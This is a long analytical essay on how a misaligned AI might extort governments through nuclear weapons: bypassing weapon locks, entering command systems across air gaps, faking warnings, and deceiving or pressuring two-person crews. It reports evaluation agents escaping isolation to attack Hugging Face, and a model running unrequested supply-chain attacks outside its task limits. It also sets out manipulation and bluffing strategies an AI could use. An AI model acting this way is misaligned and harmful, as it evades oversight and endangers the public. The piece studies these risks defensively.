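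Anderson gives reasons to take the claim seriously. The designers assumed that a hostile government might steal a whole shipment of bombs and sacrifice several of them, along with some of its technicians, to get one to work. Competing agencies test the devices by trying to break them. In one test, a control device destroyed itself but left millimetre-sized fragments of a chip intact. Engineers then rewrote the software to store the key in two parts, too far apart on the chip for any such fragment to hold both.

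Caution is also warranted because the people who know how good the locks are can't publish the evidence, and outsiders can't test them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), part of a safety manual, describes PALs more modestly than Stein and Feaver do, as devices that "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts from achieving a nuclear detonation". From the open literature, Bellovin judges that the early locks could be bypassed, though with difficulty, and that the category F lock apparently can't be.

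The Department's later handbook describes two further protections. Command disablement lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion. Active protection detects an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. Neither is on every weapon, so the claim that a national laboratory would fail may hold only for the best-protected weapons, and a stolen weapon might not be one of them.

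For a government facing a deadline, a long enough delay can be as good as prevention. If the lock would take thieves a month to bypass and searchers need a week to find the weapon, the searchers would recover it in time. An AI might stretch the search past a month by moving the weapon between helpers who didn't know one another.

### The code outside the weapon

Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the code to a weapon's lock. If circumstances demanded it, the government could even give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness, and the degree of control, that existed before the lock. He meant this to reassure people who worried about delay. It also means that a government can cancel most of the lock's protection by moving the code closer to the weapon, and it has a reason to do so in a crisis.

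Bellovin writes that in peacetime, air force bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form. The codes on the president's card and in the briefcase that follows him establish who is giving an order, and don't unlock any warhead. Bellovin suggests that the order releasing the weapons could carry the key that decrypts the codes at the base. If so, an AI that copied a base's files would have only encrypted codes, and could check a guess only at a weapon.

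Anderson explains that a technician who opens a weapon to replace its power supply may be able to learn its code, so it would be reckless to give every weapon the same one. But the president needs to be able to release thousands of weapons with a single message. The solution is to derive each weapon's code from a master code by a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse, so that a technician who learns one weapon's code can't work out the master code.

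Anderson states that US nuclear systems now use public-key cryptography. Bellovin, writing 16 years earlier, found no sign of it in the locks themselves, apart from a late-1980s prototype that never went into service. They may be describing different parts of the system or different decades.

A separate code switches off the tamper protection so that technicians can work on the weapon. Anderson warns designers to think of all the ways an attacker might manipulate maintenance staff, and an AI would be well suited to trying many of them. It could learn who does the work, impersonate a supervisor or supplier, and ask for something that looked routine. A technician would be a more promising target than the president, though in a well-designed system the technician would know much less.

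Splitting the code among several officers can limit what any one of them can give away. If the code is 7, for example, three officers could each hold one point on the line y = 7 + 3x: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off 7 where x is zero. One officer alone can't tell which line is right, because lines of every slope pass through his point. Real schemes do the arithmetic with remainders, so that a single share reveals nothing about the code.

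Adding dimensions allows more elaborate rules about who can arm a weapon. In Anderson's illustration, two British cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could do so if the prime minister were assassinated. He traces military interest in such schemes to a late-1970s worry that a Soviet strike on Washington might leave the arsenal intact but unusable.

Having more holders makes the weapon more likely to work after such a strike, but gives an extortionist more people to approach. If each holder has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving up a share, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.03 per cent with three holders and 0.43 per cent with ten, about 14 times higher. Both chances would be higher if whatever persuaded one holder also worked on the others.

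Software now handles much of the code management. Work on a code management system began in 1995, and the system became fully operational in November 2001. By the spring of 2004 it covered every American PAL. Staff use its nine software products and five hardware products to recode, lock and manage the weapons. Such equipment can have ordinary software faults. For example, a cryptographic processor fitted to weapons in 1997 had a potential year-2000 problem.

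A flaw in the software that creates or loads codes could matter more than a weakness in any single lock, because it might expose many codes before anyone touched a weapon. How well the government isolates the computers that run this software is largely secret. An AI that obtained a code would still need someone beside the right weapon to enter it, though it could use the code to make a bluff more convincing.

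### Eight zeroes

The best-known failure of a nuclear code involved no intruder. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman, America's main land-based missile, maintained that its launch code was 00000000 until 1977. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off deciding whether to fit locks to the missiles until they had a feasibility report. The missiles eventually got a coded launch control. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary to Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about those controls at the time.

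In a document for Congress, the Air Force stated that a code of eight zeroes "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied that before 1977, crews had to set a panel in the underground launch centre to eight zeroes before they turned their keys, that they all knew the number, and that the missiles would not accept a launch command without it. The two statements can technically both be true. No crew had ever launched a Minuteman in war, so the Air Force could deny that anyone had used the code without denying that it was eight zeroes.

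Bellovin disputes Blair's terminology more than his facts. A PAL is part of the weapon and sits inside its tamper-resistant barrier, while the Minuteman panel controlled the missile. He was not particularly surprised by the all-zero codes, since the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction might prevent a launch. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) adds that many senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took his order as an insult. The coded control was meant to restrain the officers who turned the keys, and Bellovin credits Blair with getting real codes installed by going to Congress. Blair's account therefore seems likely to be right in substance, but it isn't evidence against the locks inside warheads.

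An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, so a random one would have been very hard to guess in a few tries. But if the whole crew force knew the code, an AI would only have had to ask one of them. The odds of guessing a code don't account for an owner who makes it easy to get because he fears being locked out more than he fears a thief, which is a simple form of the always/never dilemma.

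### Ukraine's weapons without codes

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory. It had physical control of the weapons but could not operate them, because Russia controlled the electronic locks and the command system. In 1994 it agreed to have the weapons destroyed and to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. On the face of it, the locks kept a government from using any of the thousands of weapons it held for three years.

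Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory as part of a political settlement, so the case doesn't show whether the locks would have defeated a determined effort to use them. Ukraine had engineers and factories that had built missiles for the Soviet Union. With enough time, it might have replaced the controls, or taken warheads apart and rebuilt them under its own control. The obstacles would have included cost, foreign pressure and the loss of Russian maintenance, as well as the missing codes. Russia controlled both the locks and the command system, so the case also doesn't show how much each contributed to preventing Ukraine from using the weapons.

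A gang hiding one stolen warhead would be in a much worse position than Ukraine was. It would have no spare weapons to learn from and no factory, and much of the world's police and armed forces would be looking for it. An AI would be closer to Ukraine's position if it partnered with a government, for instance one it had won over with engineering advice. The government could provide laboratories and protection from searchers. The lock would still delay the partners, but a delay of a year or two would matter little if nobody could take the weapon back.

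### Which arsenals have locks

Even in the American arsenal, how many weapons have a PAL depends on what counts as one. Anderson writes that PALs protect most US nuclear devices. According to other accounts, every American weapon had one by 1997, with the Navy's fitted last. Bellovin writes that the Navy's submarine missiles received a launch control, and that the Department of Defense defines PALs broadly enough to include devices that prevent launching as well as arming. The difference would matter after a theft, because a launch control stops the crew from firing the missile but stays behind if thieves take the warhead.

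British submarine crews, by contrast, can use their missiles without being sent a code. According to Anderson, the arming material is kept in safes controlled by the boat's officers, together with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the missiles. The government wanted the boats to be able to retaliate even if everyone entitled to send a code was dead. Stealing a code would therefore not help an AI, which would have to win over several officers on a submarine at sea.

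The United States helped France in the early 1970s. US law and treaty obligations prevented it from handing over designs, so French scientists described their own work and the Americans told them when their approach was wrong.

Bellovin says the Soviet Union turned down the lock design the United States offered in 1971, while other accounts say it developed a similar system. Both could be true if it refused the American design and later built its own. The electronic locks on the weapons in Ukraine suggest it had done so by 1991. An AI trying to take control of Russian weapons today would probably have to get past codes as well as watchful officers.

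China asked the United States for code-lock technology in the 1990s. The Clinton administration refused, fearing it would reveal too much about American weapon design, and what China uses now is not publicly known. Pakistan worried that American locks would contain a hidden switch for turning its weapons off, and US officials said in 2007 that they believed it had developed its own version. In 2004 Bellovin listed Israel and India as open questions, and there is no reliable public account of North Korea's controls. People outside these governments know most about the American locks, but an extortionist could target another country's weapons.

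### The material inside

Even a perfect PAL only stops a weapon from working as designed. It does not protect the plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside. Some of the protective mechanisms Anderson mentions would wreck the weapon by scattering its plutonium, which prevents a nuclear explosion but leaves contamination. An extortionist who couldn't fire a stolen warhead could still threaten to spread its contents, or have people try to make a cruder bomb from them, which would take specialists, a workshop and time. A government would therefore have to rely on guards to prevent the theft and on searchers to recover the weapon quickly.

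## Whether software can reach a nuclear command system

An AI that could send a convincing launch order would not have to steal a weapon or bypass its lock. The crew receiving the order would already have the weapon and would launch it for the AI. An intruder might disrupt parts of the American command system or feed it false data. Getting a crew to accept a false order would be much harder, because crews check orders against sealed secret codes they already hold.

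The command system is too spread out for anyone to isolate it like a single computer. Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, undersea cables and simple phone lines. Some of the infrastructure is commercial. The armed services added the parts over decades without anyone designing the whole system.

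### From the president to the launch crew

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows an imagined Russian attack from the first warning to the launch crews. Software matters most at the start, when computers combine data from infrared satellites and ground radars, and officers judge whether the result looks like an attack. If it does, the command centre at the Pentagon connects the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. They confer over secure lines and follow a script. They might have 15 to 30 minutes if the missiles are long-range, but only a few if they come from a nearby submarine.

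The decision to launch belongs to the president alone. The Congressional Research Service (2021) cites a memo in which General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, placed himself in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. If the president ordered a launch, the chairman would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its consequences.

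Because the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, the people receiving the order must confirm that it comes from him. He identifies himself with codes on a card called the "biscuit", which he keeps with him. Brookings (2020) lists communication tools and a codebook among the contents of his briefcase, the "football". This step therefore relies more on a card and a voice than on software.

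Staff at the command centre then turn his decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order to the forces. They send it by several routes at once, including radio, satellites, and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines at very low frequencies. Each crew checks the message using sealed authenticators, whose codes are valid only for a limited time. Two people have to confirm it independently. The procedures also divide the necessary information so that nobody knows enough to arm or launch a weapon alone.

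| Step | What carries it | What an intruder in the software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sensors, data links and software | Show a false attack or hide a real one |
| Conference | Voice over secure lines | Listen in or cut people off |
| President's identification | A card and a voice | Little without the codes |
| Launch message | Coding equipment, then cable, radio and satellite | Delay or block it |
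| Crew's check | Sealed codes and two people | Little without the codes |
| Arming and launch | Unlocking codes, crew actions and dedicated circuits | Interfere with the equipment |

The last column is an inference from the public description of each step. It suggests that an intruder could interfere with an order at more steps than it could create one.

### Reading and disrupting

An intruder that only read a system's traffic might learn which units were on alert or who worked where, though encryption would hide much of the traffic. This would bring the intruder no closer to a launch, but could help it choose which staff to approach and make a bluff more convincing.

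Disruption is more serious, and a 2010 accident gives some idea of what it could look like. On October 23, launch officers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. The Independent reported that these were a ninth of the country's land-based missiles. The squadron's five launch centres regularly query each missile about its condition, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the queries had fallen out of step and jammed the link.

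Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, who headed the Air Force's nuclear command, said the fault was probably in a single launch centre. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*, he said that normal contact returned once crews isolated that centre and shut it down. The Associated Press reported in *Air Force teams working to isolate missile glitch* that investigators suspected a part small enough to hold in one hand, or its installation.

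A small fault left the crews unable to monitor the missiles. Officials found no evidence of foul play, but they could not rule it out at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that crews saw "launch facility down" warnings and that the Air Force hurriedly inspected the silos to make sure nobody had broken in. An account quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) adds that the fault also affected security features built into the missile system.

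Losing contact brought no missile closer to launching, because it does not give a crew an order to launch. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it had never lost the ability to launch. As a fallback, airborne crews can send launch commands to the land-based missiles, and if the ground command centres stop working, a senior officer aboard an aircraft can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. These fallbacks make the system harder to silence, but they also give the government more places to protect from which an order could come.

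A loss of communications may be less safe in other countries. Each British submarine carries a letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if all communications are lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. A 45-minute fault would not lead a captain to open the letter, but an intruder who could prolong the outage would have more influence over a crew that has instructions for a long one.

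For an extortionist, the main use of disruption would be to make a larger threat believable. Suppose officials see a 1 per cent chance that an AI can launch a missile. The AI then says that a squadron will lose contact at noon, and it does. Assume that an AI able to launch could certainly arrange this, and that one unable to launch would manage it one time in ten. The chance that it can launch rises to

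0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1)

or about 9 per cent. In the earlier example with an attack costing 1,000 and a demand costing 10, yielding made sense above 2 per cent. The outage would therefore change the government's decision even though the AI probably couldn't launch anything. An AI that had done nothing might also claim credit for an accidental fault, although it would look less convincing if it spoke up only afterwards.

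### False warnings

An intruder who fed in a false warning would be trying to deceive the weapons' owners rather than control their equipment. Warning systems have produced false alarms without any intruder. In 1979 a training tape caused the American warning system to report a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a failed computer chip caused a similar false alarm. Nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert both times. In 1979 officials held a conference to assess the threat, but they did not go on to hold the conference meant for an attack under way.

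The main protection against such errors is a rule that warnings should draw on two independent sources that use different physical principles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect a missile's heat and radars detect radio waves reflected off it, so a broken radar doesn't produce a matching infrared signal. An intruder would have to fake signs of the same attack in the data from both kinds of sensor.

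This works only if the two sources are independent. Suppose an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of convincingly faking each one. If they are independent, it has a 0.25 per cent chance of faking both. If it also has a 3 per cent chance of corrupting something both depend on, such as the software that combines them, its overall chance rises to about 3.2 per cent, almost all of it from the shared part. Nobody outside the government knows the real numbers, but adding sensors does little good if every reading passes through the same software.

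Even a completely convincing false warning would not launch anything by itself. The president would have to decide to retaliate before any warhead landed, and the United States deliberately doesn't say whether it would retaliate that early or wait. A false warning is also an awkward tool for extortion, because a government that an AI had threatened with a fake attack would have good reason to distrust the next alarm. The danger is that officials might then doubt a real warning.

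The AI could get around this difficulty by threatening to deceive a different nuclear power. The victim could warn the other government, but a hostile government might think the warning was a trick. Such a threat would be hard to control, since the AI could not know whether its false alarm would lead to a launch, a higher alert or nothing. An AI that depended on power stations and data centres in both countries would also put itself at risk.

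### Why a false order is harder

To make a crew accept a false order, an intruder would need a secret code that the crew already holds. Breaking into a radio link might let the intruder send a message, but it would not supply the code. Copying an earlier genuine message would not help much either, because the codes expire.

The real format is secret, but if an authenticator consisted of six random letters, there would be 26^6, or about 309 million, possibilities. A forger who sent a thousand messages with different guesses would have roughly one chance in 309,000 of getting one right, and the crews would have reported the failures long before the thousandth message. Faster computers wouldn't improve the forger's odds, just as they don't help with guessing the code to a weapon's lock.

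The other three results do not require a secret of this kind. An intruder can disrupt a link by damaging any part they can reach, and can create a false warning by changing what a screen shows. But a false order has to be right in every detail, and the people receiving it are instructed to look for mistakes. Even if the crew accepts it, they still need the codes for the weapons' own locks, which reportedly come with a genuine order.

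This reasoning is weakest at the sending end. The command centre must have matching codes or equipment that can produce them, because otherwise its own orders would fail the check. The secret therefore exists in at least two places. If people at the command centre take the code from a sealed packet, an AI would have to get it through one of them. If a computer produces the code, that computer's security matters as much as the seal on the crew's copy. Public accounts don't show which arrangement is closer to the truth, so the argument that a false order would fail is strong in principle, but outsiders haven't tested it.

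### What an air gap leaves

An air gap prevents a live connection, so an intruder outside can't explore the system, correct a mistake or see whether an instruction worked. But the people who maintain isolated equipment still bring in updates, test devices and removable drives, and suppliers deliver parts with software already installed. Any of these can carry malicious code across the gap, whether or not the person bringing it knows.

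The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers identified in 2010, after it had reached the equipment that ran Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control system had no internet connection, and the worm probably got in on removable drives after infecting contractors' computers. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing the operators normal readings. By outside estimates, it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Press reports attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

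Stuxnet shows that malware can damage isolated nuclear equipment and deceive its operators with false readings. It could succeed by wearing machines out over months, and it did not have to produce a secret code that a suspicious crew would check. But an extortionist who wanted to launch a missile would need many parts of the system to work correctly at a particular moment.

The operation also took extensive preparation. Its makers knew the plant's equipment in detail and reportedly tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. An AI could probably write such code faster than people, but it would still need to find out what equipment was on the isolated network. A large AI model is also too big to run on an industrial controller, so the AI would have to send a simpler program and rely on it to work without further instructions. This is an inference from the size of current models, and the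 size limit would matter less if the isolated site had powerful computers.

A nuclear command system can't be strictly air-gapped as a whole, because parts of it must receive messages by radio. A submarine must receive them from thousands of kilometres away, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can send radio signals. The government can keep these links off the internet, but it must rely on encryption and authentication to reject messages from the wrong sender.

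### New equipment, new connections

The system's age gives it some accidental protection. Hays notes that many of its core parts use old or analogue technology, which reduces exposure to some modern cyberattacks. The United States is now replacing much of it with digital equipment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the Pentagon would spend $154 billion to sustain and modernise NC3 from 2025 to 2034.

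Digital equipment can be faster, more resilient and easier to repair, but Hays sees growing risks where old and new parts meet. Those connections can be vulnerable to malware, false signals and attacks that overload a system. Cortino and Murphy add that the new communications rely increasingly on internet-like networks and digital services, which may not have been proven in all the conditions a nuclear war would create.

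Nuclear command systems will mix old and new equipment for a long time. The Navy plans to keep its E-6B command aircraft flying until fiscal year 2038, and the Air Force does not expect the replacement for its E-4B command aircraft until the mid-to-late 2030s. Defense Daily's *GAO* reported that the Sentinel missile, which is to replace the Minuteman, is still being restructured after a large cost overrun. Each delay extends how long engineers must connect equipment from different decades.

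The military certifies its existing warning and communications satellites as a closed system, checking from end to end that it will do exactly what it should, even under attack. Newer designs combine many cheaper satellites, commercial services and AI tools. Hays warns that the military is deploying networks that may contribute to nuclear command faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. Ordinary military users also share some of the nuclear links. They account for most of the traffic on the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which also carry nuclear orders.

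Congress requires an annual assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack, and later told the Pentagon to build its cyber defences around specific threats. It also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of weapons, command systems and warning systems, partly to find cyber risks that could lead to unauthorised or accidental use. These requirements show that officials take the danger seriously, but the public can't see the detailed results, so it can't judge how large the danger is.

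GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, notes that most American nuclear capabilities date from the Cold War and that the government is modernising virtually all of them. A 2022 GAO audit, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, found that the agency that builds and maintains the warheads had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk, including in its industrial equipment and weapons-related computing. Its contractors also varied in how well they oversaw their subcontractors' security. The agency may have fixed these problems since then, and none of them is itself a way to launch a missile. But they concern suppliers and maintenance, which are routes into a system that an air gap does not close.

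A military could also deliberately add AI to its nuclear command system while modernising it. Strategic Command says it will use AI to speed up human decisions. Hays says AI could combine sensor data, suggest options in a crisis, and reroute communications after an attack. He reports no explicit American decision to put AI at the critical points of nuclear decision-making, and most analysts he cites want it limited to support roles.

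An AI could be dangerous even in a supporting role if it were misaligned. Software that repairs communications needs permission to change how messages travel, and software that combines sensor data influences what the president sees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that poor oversight of a powerful AI is a vulnerability that could turn the AI itself into a threat. The report recommends independent review and audit logs for high-risk uses, including systems close to nuclear ones. In the best case, defensive AI would catch intruders that people miss. Designers could get much of that benefit and limit the danger by letting the AI raise an alarm but not alter a message.

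### What AI systems have done so far

AI systems have already broken into real networks, though no public case involves a nuclear command system. In the most relevant case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored them.

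The attack took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's report, the company found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. An extortionist's deadline could easily expire in that time. The incident also shows that isolation can fail when its designers underestimate the software inside, even if that software has no plan to harm anyone.

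The Hugging Face case is strong evidence against trusting a system merely because someone has labelled it isolated, but it is weak evidence that AI could get into a classified network or launch a missile. Hugging Face is a commercial company whose business depends on being online, and the agents evidently had some route to it. They did not have to reach a network with no outside connection, obtain a code from a sealed packet or persuade a military crew to act.

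A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or equipment that the target trusts. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web in September 2026, reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the task's limits.

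The tests were all simulated, so they don't show how often the model would succeed against real suppliers, let alone those that serve isolated military equipment. But suppliers are one of the few ways across an air gap, and the difference between the two models is large, so a government that bases its defences on what last year's models could do could be badly out of date.

Small improvements in an AI's reliability at each step can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. The Institute's tests in April and May 2026 included a simulated network attack with 32 steps. If an AI had a 95 per cent chance of completing each step of an attack that long, independently of the others, it would complete the whole attack about 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would do so about 72 per cent of the time. It could improve its chances further by retrying failed steps.

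Progress in AI threatens the parts of the command system that depend on an intruder's lack of skill much more than those that depend on a secret code, because skill is less help in guessing a code.

### Promises of human control

Governments have committed to keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal year 2025 sets out a policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, and names three: the way weapons work, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to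 begin or end nuclear use.

The agreement between Biden and Xi concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not settle how much AI may shape the information behind that decision. Section 1638 is broader because it includes the validation of messages, but it states a policy without prescribing a design. Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

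They also bind governments rather than intruders, so they help against a break-in only through the equipment and procedures that governments build to fulfil them. An intruder who controls every computer on the route still needs two people to act if the launch physically requires them. But if a person only approves what a screen recommends, the intruder may need to control only that screen.

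## Whether two people can be deceived, paid or pressured together

An AI that can't supply a launch order's secret codes could still look for people to act for it. The two-person rule means that one helper is never enough. The rule is strongest in an American missile launch centre in peacetime, where even a crew that wanted to launch would lack a code it needed. It is weaker where people store, move and repair weapons. In both settings, the rule fails if both people go wrong for the same reason, and an AI in contact with both could supply that reason.

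### In the launch centre

A Minuteman crew has two officers in an underground launch centre. They keep the sealed authenticators for checking orders in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. Each officer also has one of the two launch keys, and the crew must turn both at the same moment. The key switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* gives this spacing as an example of building the rule into the equipment as well as the regulations.

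One crew can't launch the missiles by itself. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the process as a vote. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch once two crews have turned their keys, even if the other six officers refuse. This suits a country that expects to lose some of its launch centres in an attack, but it also means an AI would need to deceive, pay or pressure only four officers in two places. On a submarine, launching reportedly takes the captain and three other officers.

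Four willing officers still could not launch their missiles in peacetime. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, explain that crews have the keys to fire their missiles but not the codes that unlock them, which arrive with the president's order. If the president orders a limited strike, the code unlocks only the missiles assigned to that strike. An AI that had won over every officer in the squadron would therefore still lack the codes.

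That protection could disappear once a nuclear war had started. A president who orders a limited strike has reason to release more weapons than the strike needs, because missiles can fail and communications can break down. Blair and colleagues describe a universal unlock code that would go to every crew and command post and unlock every weapon. Crews could then launch again without further approval from the president. Cancelling the code would often take a full day at a missile base, where staff have to bring in new codes and equipment. It would take longer for submarines, which might need days or weeks to return to port. Until then, crews would still have a working code, and the two-person rule would have to stop an unauthorised launch without the protection of a code lock.

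### Around the weapon

Most people with access to nuclear weapons move, inspect and repair them but never launch them. The U.S. Air Force requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a weapon. Under a 2013 Air Force instruction, each member of the team must have completed nuclear safety training and be able to spot an incorrect act promptly, so a guard who doesn't know what a technician is supposed to be doing can't serve as the second person.

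The two-person rule applies in areas the Air Force calls no-lone zones. If someone is alone in one and has a chance to tamper with a weapon, staff must report a violation even if no tampering occurred. The rule allows an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people or a weapon's security, but exercises don't count as emergencies, according to President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. The Air Force has since replaced the instruction with a broader one on nuclear safety.

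Two technicians working together against their employer would have more options than a launch crew. They couldn't arm a locked warhead, but they could damage it or help someone take it away without a code from the president. The two-person rule has less support from other safeguards here, so more depends on whether the technicians can be trusted.

The US military selects people for nuclear weapons duty through its Personnel Reliability Program. *DOD Instruction 5210.42* (President and the Bomb) lists the basic requirements, which include American citizenship, a security clearance, a new investigation every five years and an official who certifies that the person is reliable. ClearanceJobs (2025) adds that the official looks for qualities such as emotional stability, sound judgement and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The Department of Energy has a similar *Human Reliability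 Program* for people who work with nuclear explosive devices and materials. It continuously evaluates them to find those whose judgement may have suffered from illness, alcohol or drugs.

Screening makes each person harder to recruit, but the records it produces could help a recruiter. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation files on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. People undergoing these investigations fill out forms about their debts, drug use and foreign contacts. An AI with files like these could look for a weak point in every member of a unit at once. Screening also offers some protection, because someone who has already told investigators about a debt has less to fear from a threat to reveal it.

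### Why two people can be little better than one

Let p be the chance that an adversary can get any one officer to help, knowingly or not. If the two officers' decisions are independent, the chance of getting both to help is p². At p = 0.01, that is one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 for a single officer.

Their decisions may not be independent. If r is the correlation between them, the chance that both fail is

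p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If the correlation r is 0, the two officers fail independently, and if it is 1, they always fail together. With p still at 0.01 and r at 0.2, the chance that both fail is about 0.0021, roughly twenty times higher than if they failed independently. The first officer still has a 1 per cent chance of being turned, but once that has happened, the chance for the second is p + r × (1 − p), which is about 21 per cent.

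Correlation has a larger effect when a launch takes two crews. If the five crews are independent, the chance of turning at least two is about one in 10 million when r, the correlation between officers in the same crew, is 0, and about one in 23,000 when r is 0.2. An adversary who worked on the whole squadron would make the crews correlated too, which would raise the chance further.

Correlation also makes screening less effective. Halving p cuts the chance of a double failure to a quarter if the officers are independent, but only to about half if r is 0.2. Nobody has published measurements of p or r for nuclear staff, so these figures illustrate how correlation affects the risk but don't estimate its size.

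Deception probably raises r the most, because two officers with the same training see the same false message on the same screen. Software could have a similar effect without a forged message, because two technicians who ask the same AI assistant whether a step is correct are relying on a single check.

Bribery and threats have to work on each person separately, but an AI could still make both people more likely to give in together. A human recruiter often finds the second officer harder to recruit, because the first has to sound out a colleague who may report him. An AI could approach both officers itself, in separate conversations adjusted to each, so neither would have to take that risk. It could also use the same leverage on both, since two officers on one base may have the same commander, the same bank and children at the same school.

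Adding a third person helps little if the same thing could turn all three. Suppose there is a 0.2 per cent chance of something that turns everyone in the room, such as a perfectly convincing false order. Otherwise, each person has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being turned. The chance that everyone is turned is then about 0.206 per cent with two people and 0.200 per cent with three. The third person adds almost no protection because nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause.

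The Soviets divided control among a soldier, a KGB man and a political officer, who reported to different superiors. This directly addressed the risk that a single cause could compromise all three. A false message from army headquarters, for example, would not automatically have convinced the KGB man. An American crew belongs to one service and has one chain of command, so it depends more on its codes and equipment.

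The best-known test of a third officer came on the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The submarine was carrying a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow, and American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force it to the surface. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, later recalled that the captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a staff officer travelling with the boat, may have talked him out of it. Other veterans have questioned Orlov's account. If Orlov was right, heat, exhaustion and the explosions were pushing everyone aboard in the same direction, and the man who resisted did not owe his position to the captain.

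### Minot and Malmstrom

The American record includes two cases in which many people failed together, though no adversary was involved in either.

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared to send 12 cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All 12 were supposed to have dummy warheads, but six still had nuclear ones. The crew in the storage area was working from an outdated schedule. A transport crew towed the missiles away before anyone had finished checking them, and the control centre approved the move. The next morning a navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, all of which had dummy warheads, and signed for the full load. The pilot made no final check. The bomber flew to Louisiana, where an airman noticed the nuclear warheads about 36 hours after the missiles had left storage.

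The checks at Minot were not independent, because the paperwork gave everyone the same wrong expectation and each person could assume that someone earlier had looked properly. Five independent checks, each with a one in ten chance of missing the warheads, would all miss them once in 100,000 flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force relieved four senior officers of their commands and removed a bomb wing's certification for its wartime mission. The Air Force also decided to put placards on non-nuclear weapons so that crews could tell them from nuclear ones. A placard gives each person something to check that doesn't depend on the schedule, though it would be less useful against an adversary who could also change the placards.

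In the second case, launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to a monthly proficiency test, some of them by text message. The Air Force disclosed the cheating in January 2014, after investigators discovered it while looking into illegal drugs. By the end of the month they had implicated 92 officers, nearly half of the launch officers at the base, including some who had known about the cheating and kept quiet. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers believed that anything below a perfect score would damage their careers.

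If the base had paired its officers at random, nearly a quarter of the crews would have had two implicated officers. Sharing test answers is much less serious than helping an extortionist, and most of these officers would presumably have refused to do that. But all of them had passed the reliability screening, and the same pressure led dozens of them to break the same rule. The duty to report colleagues also failed, because it would have meant exposing friends over something many of the officers thought was normal.

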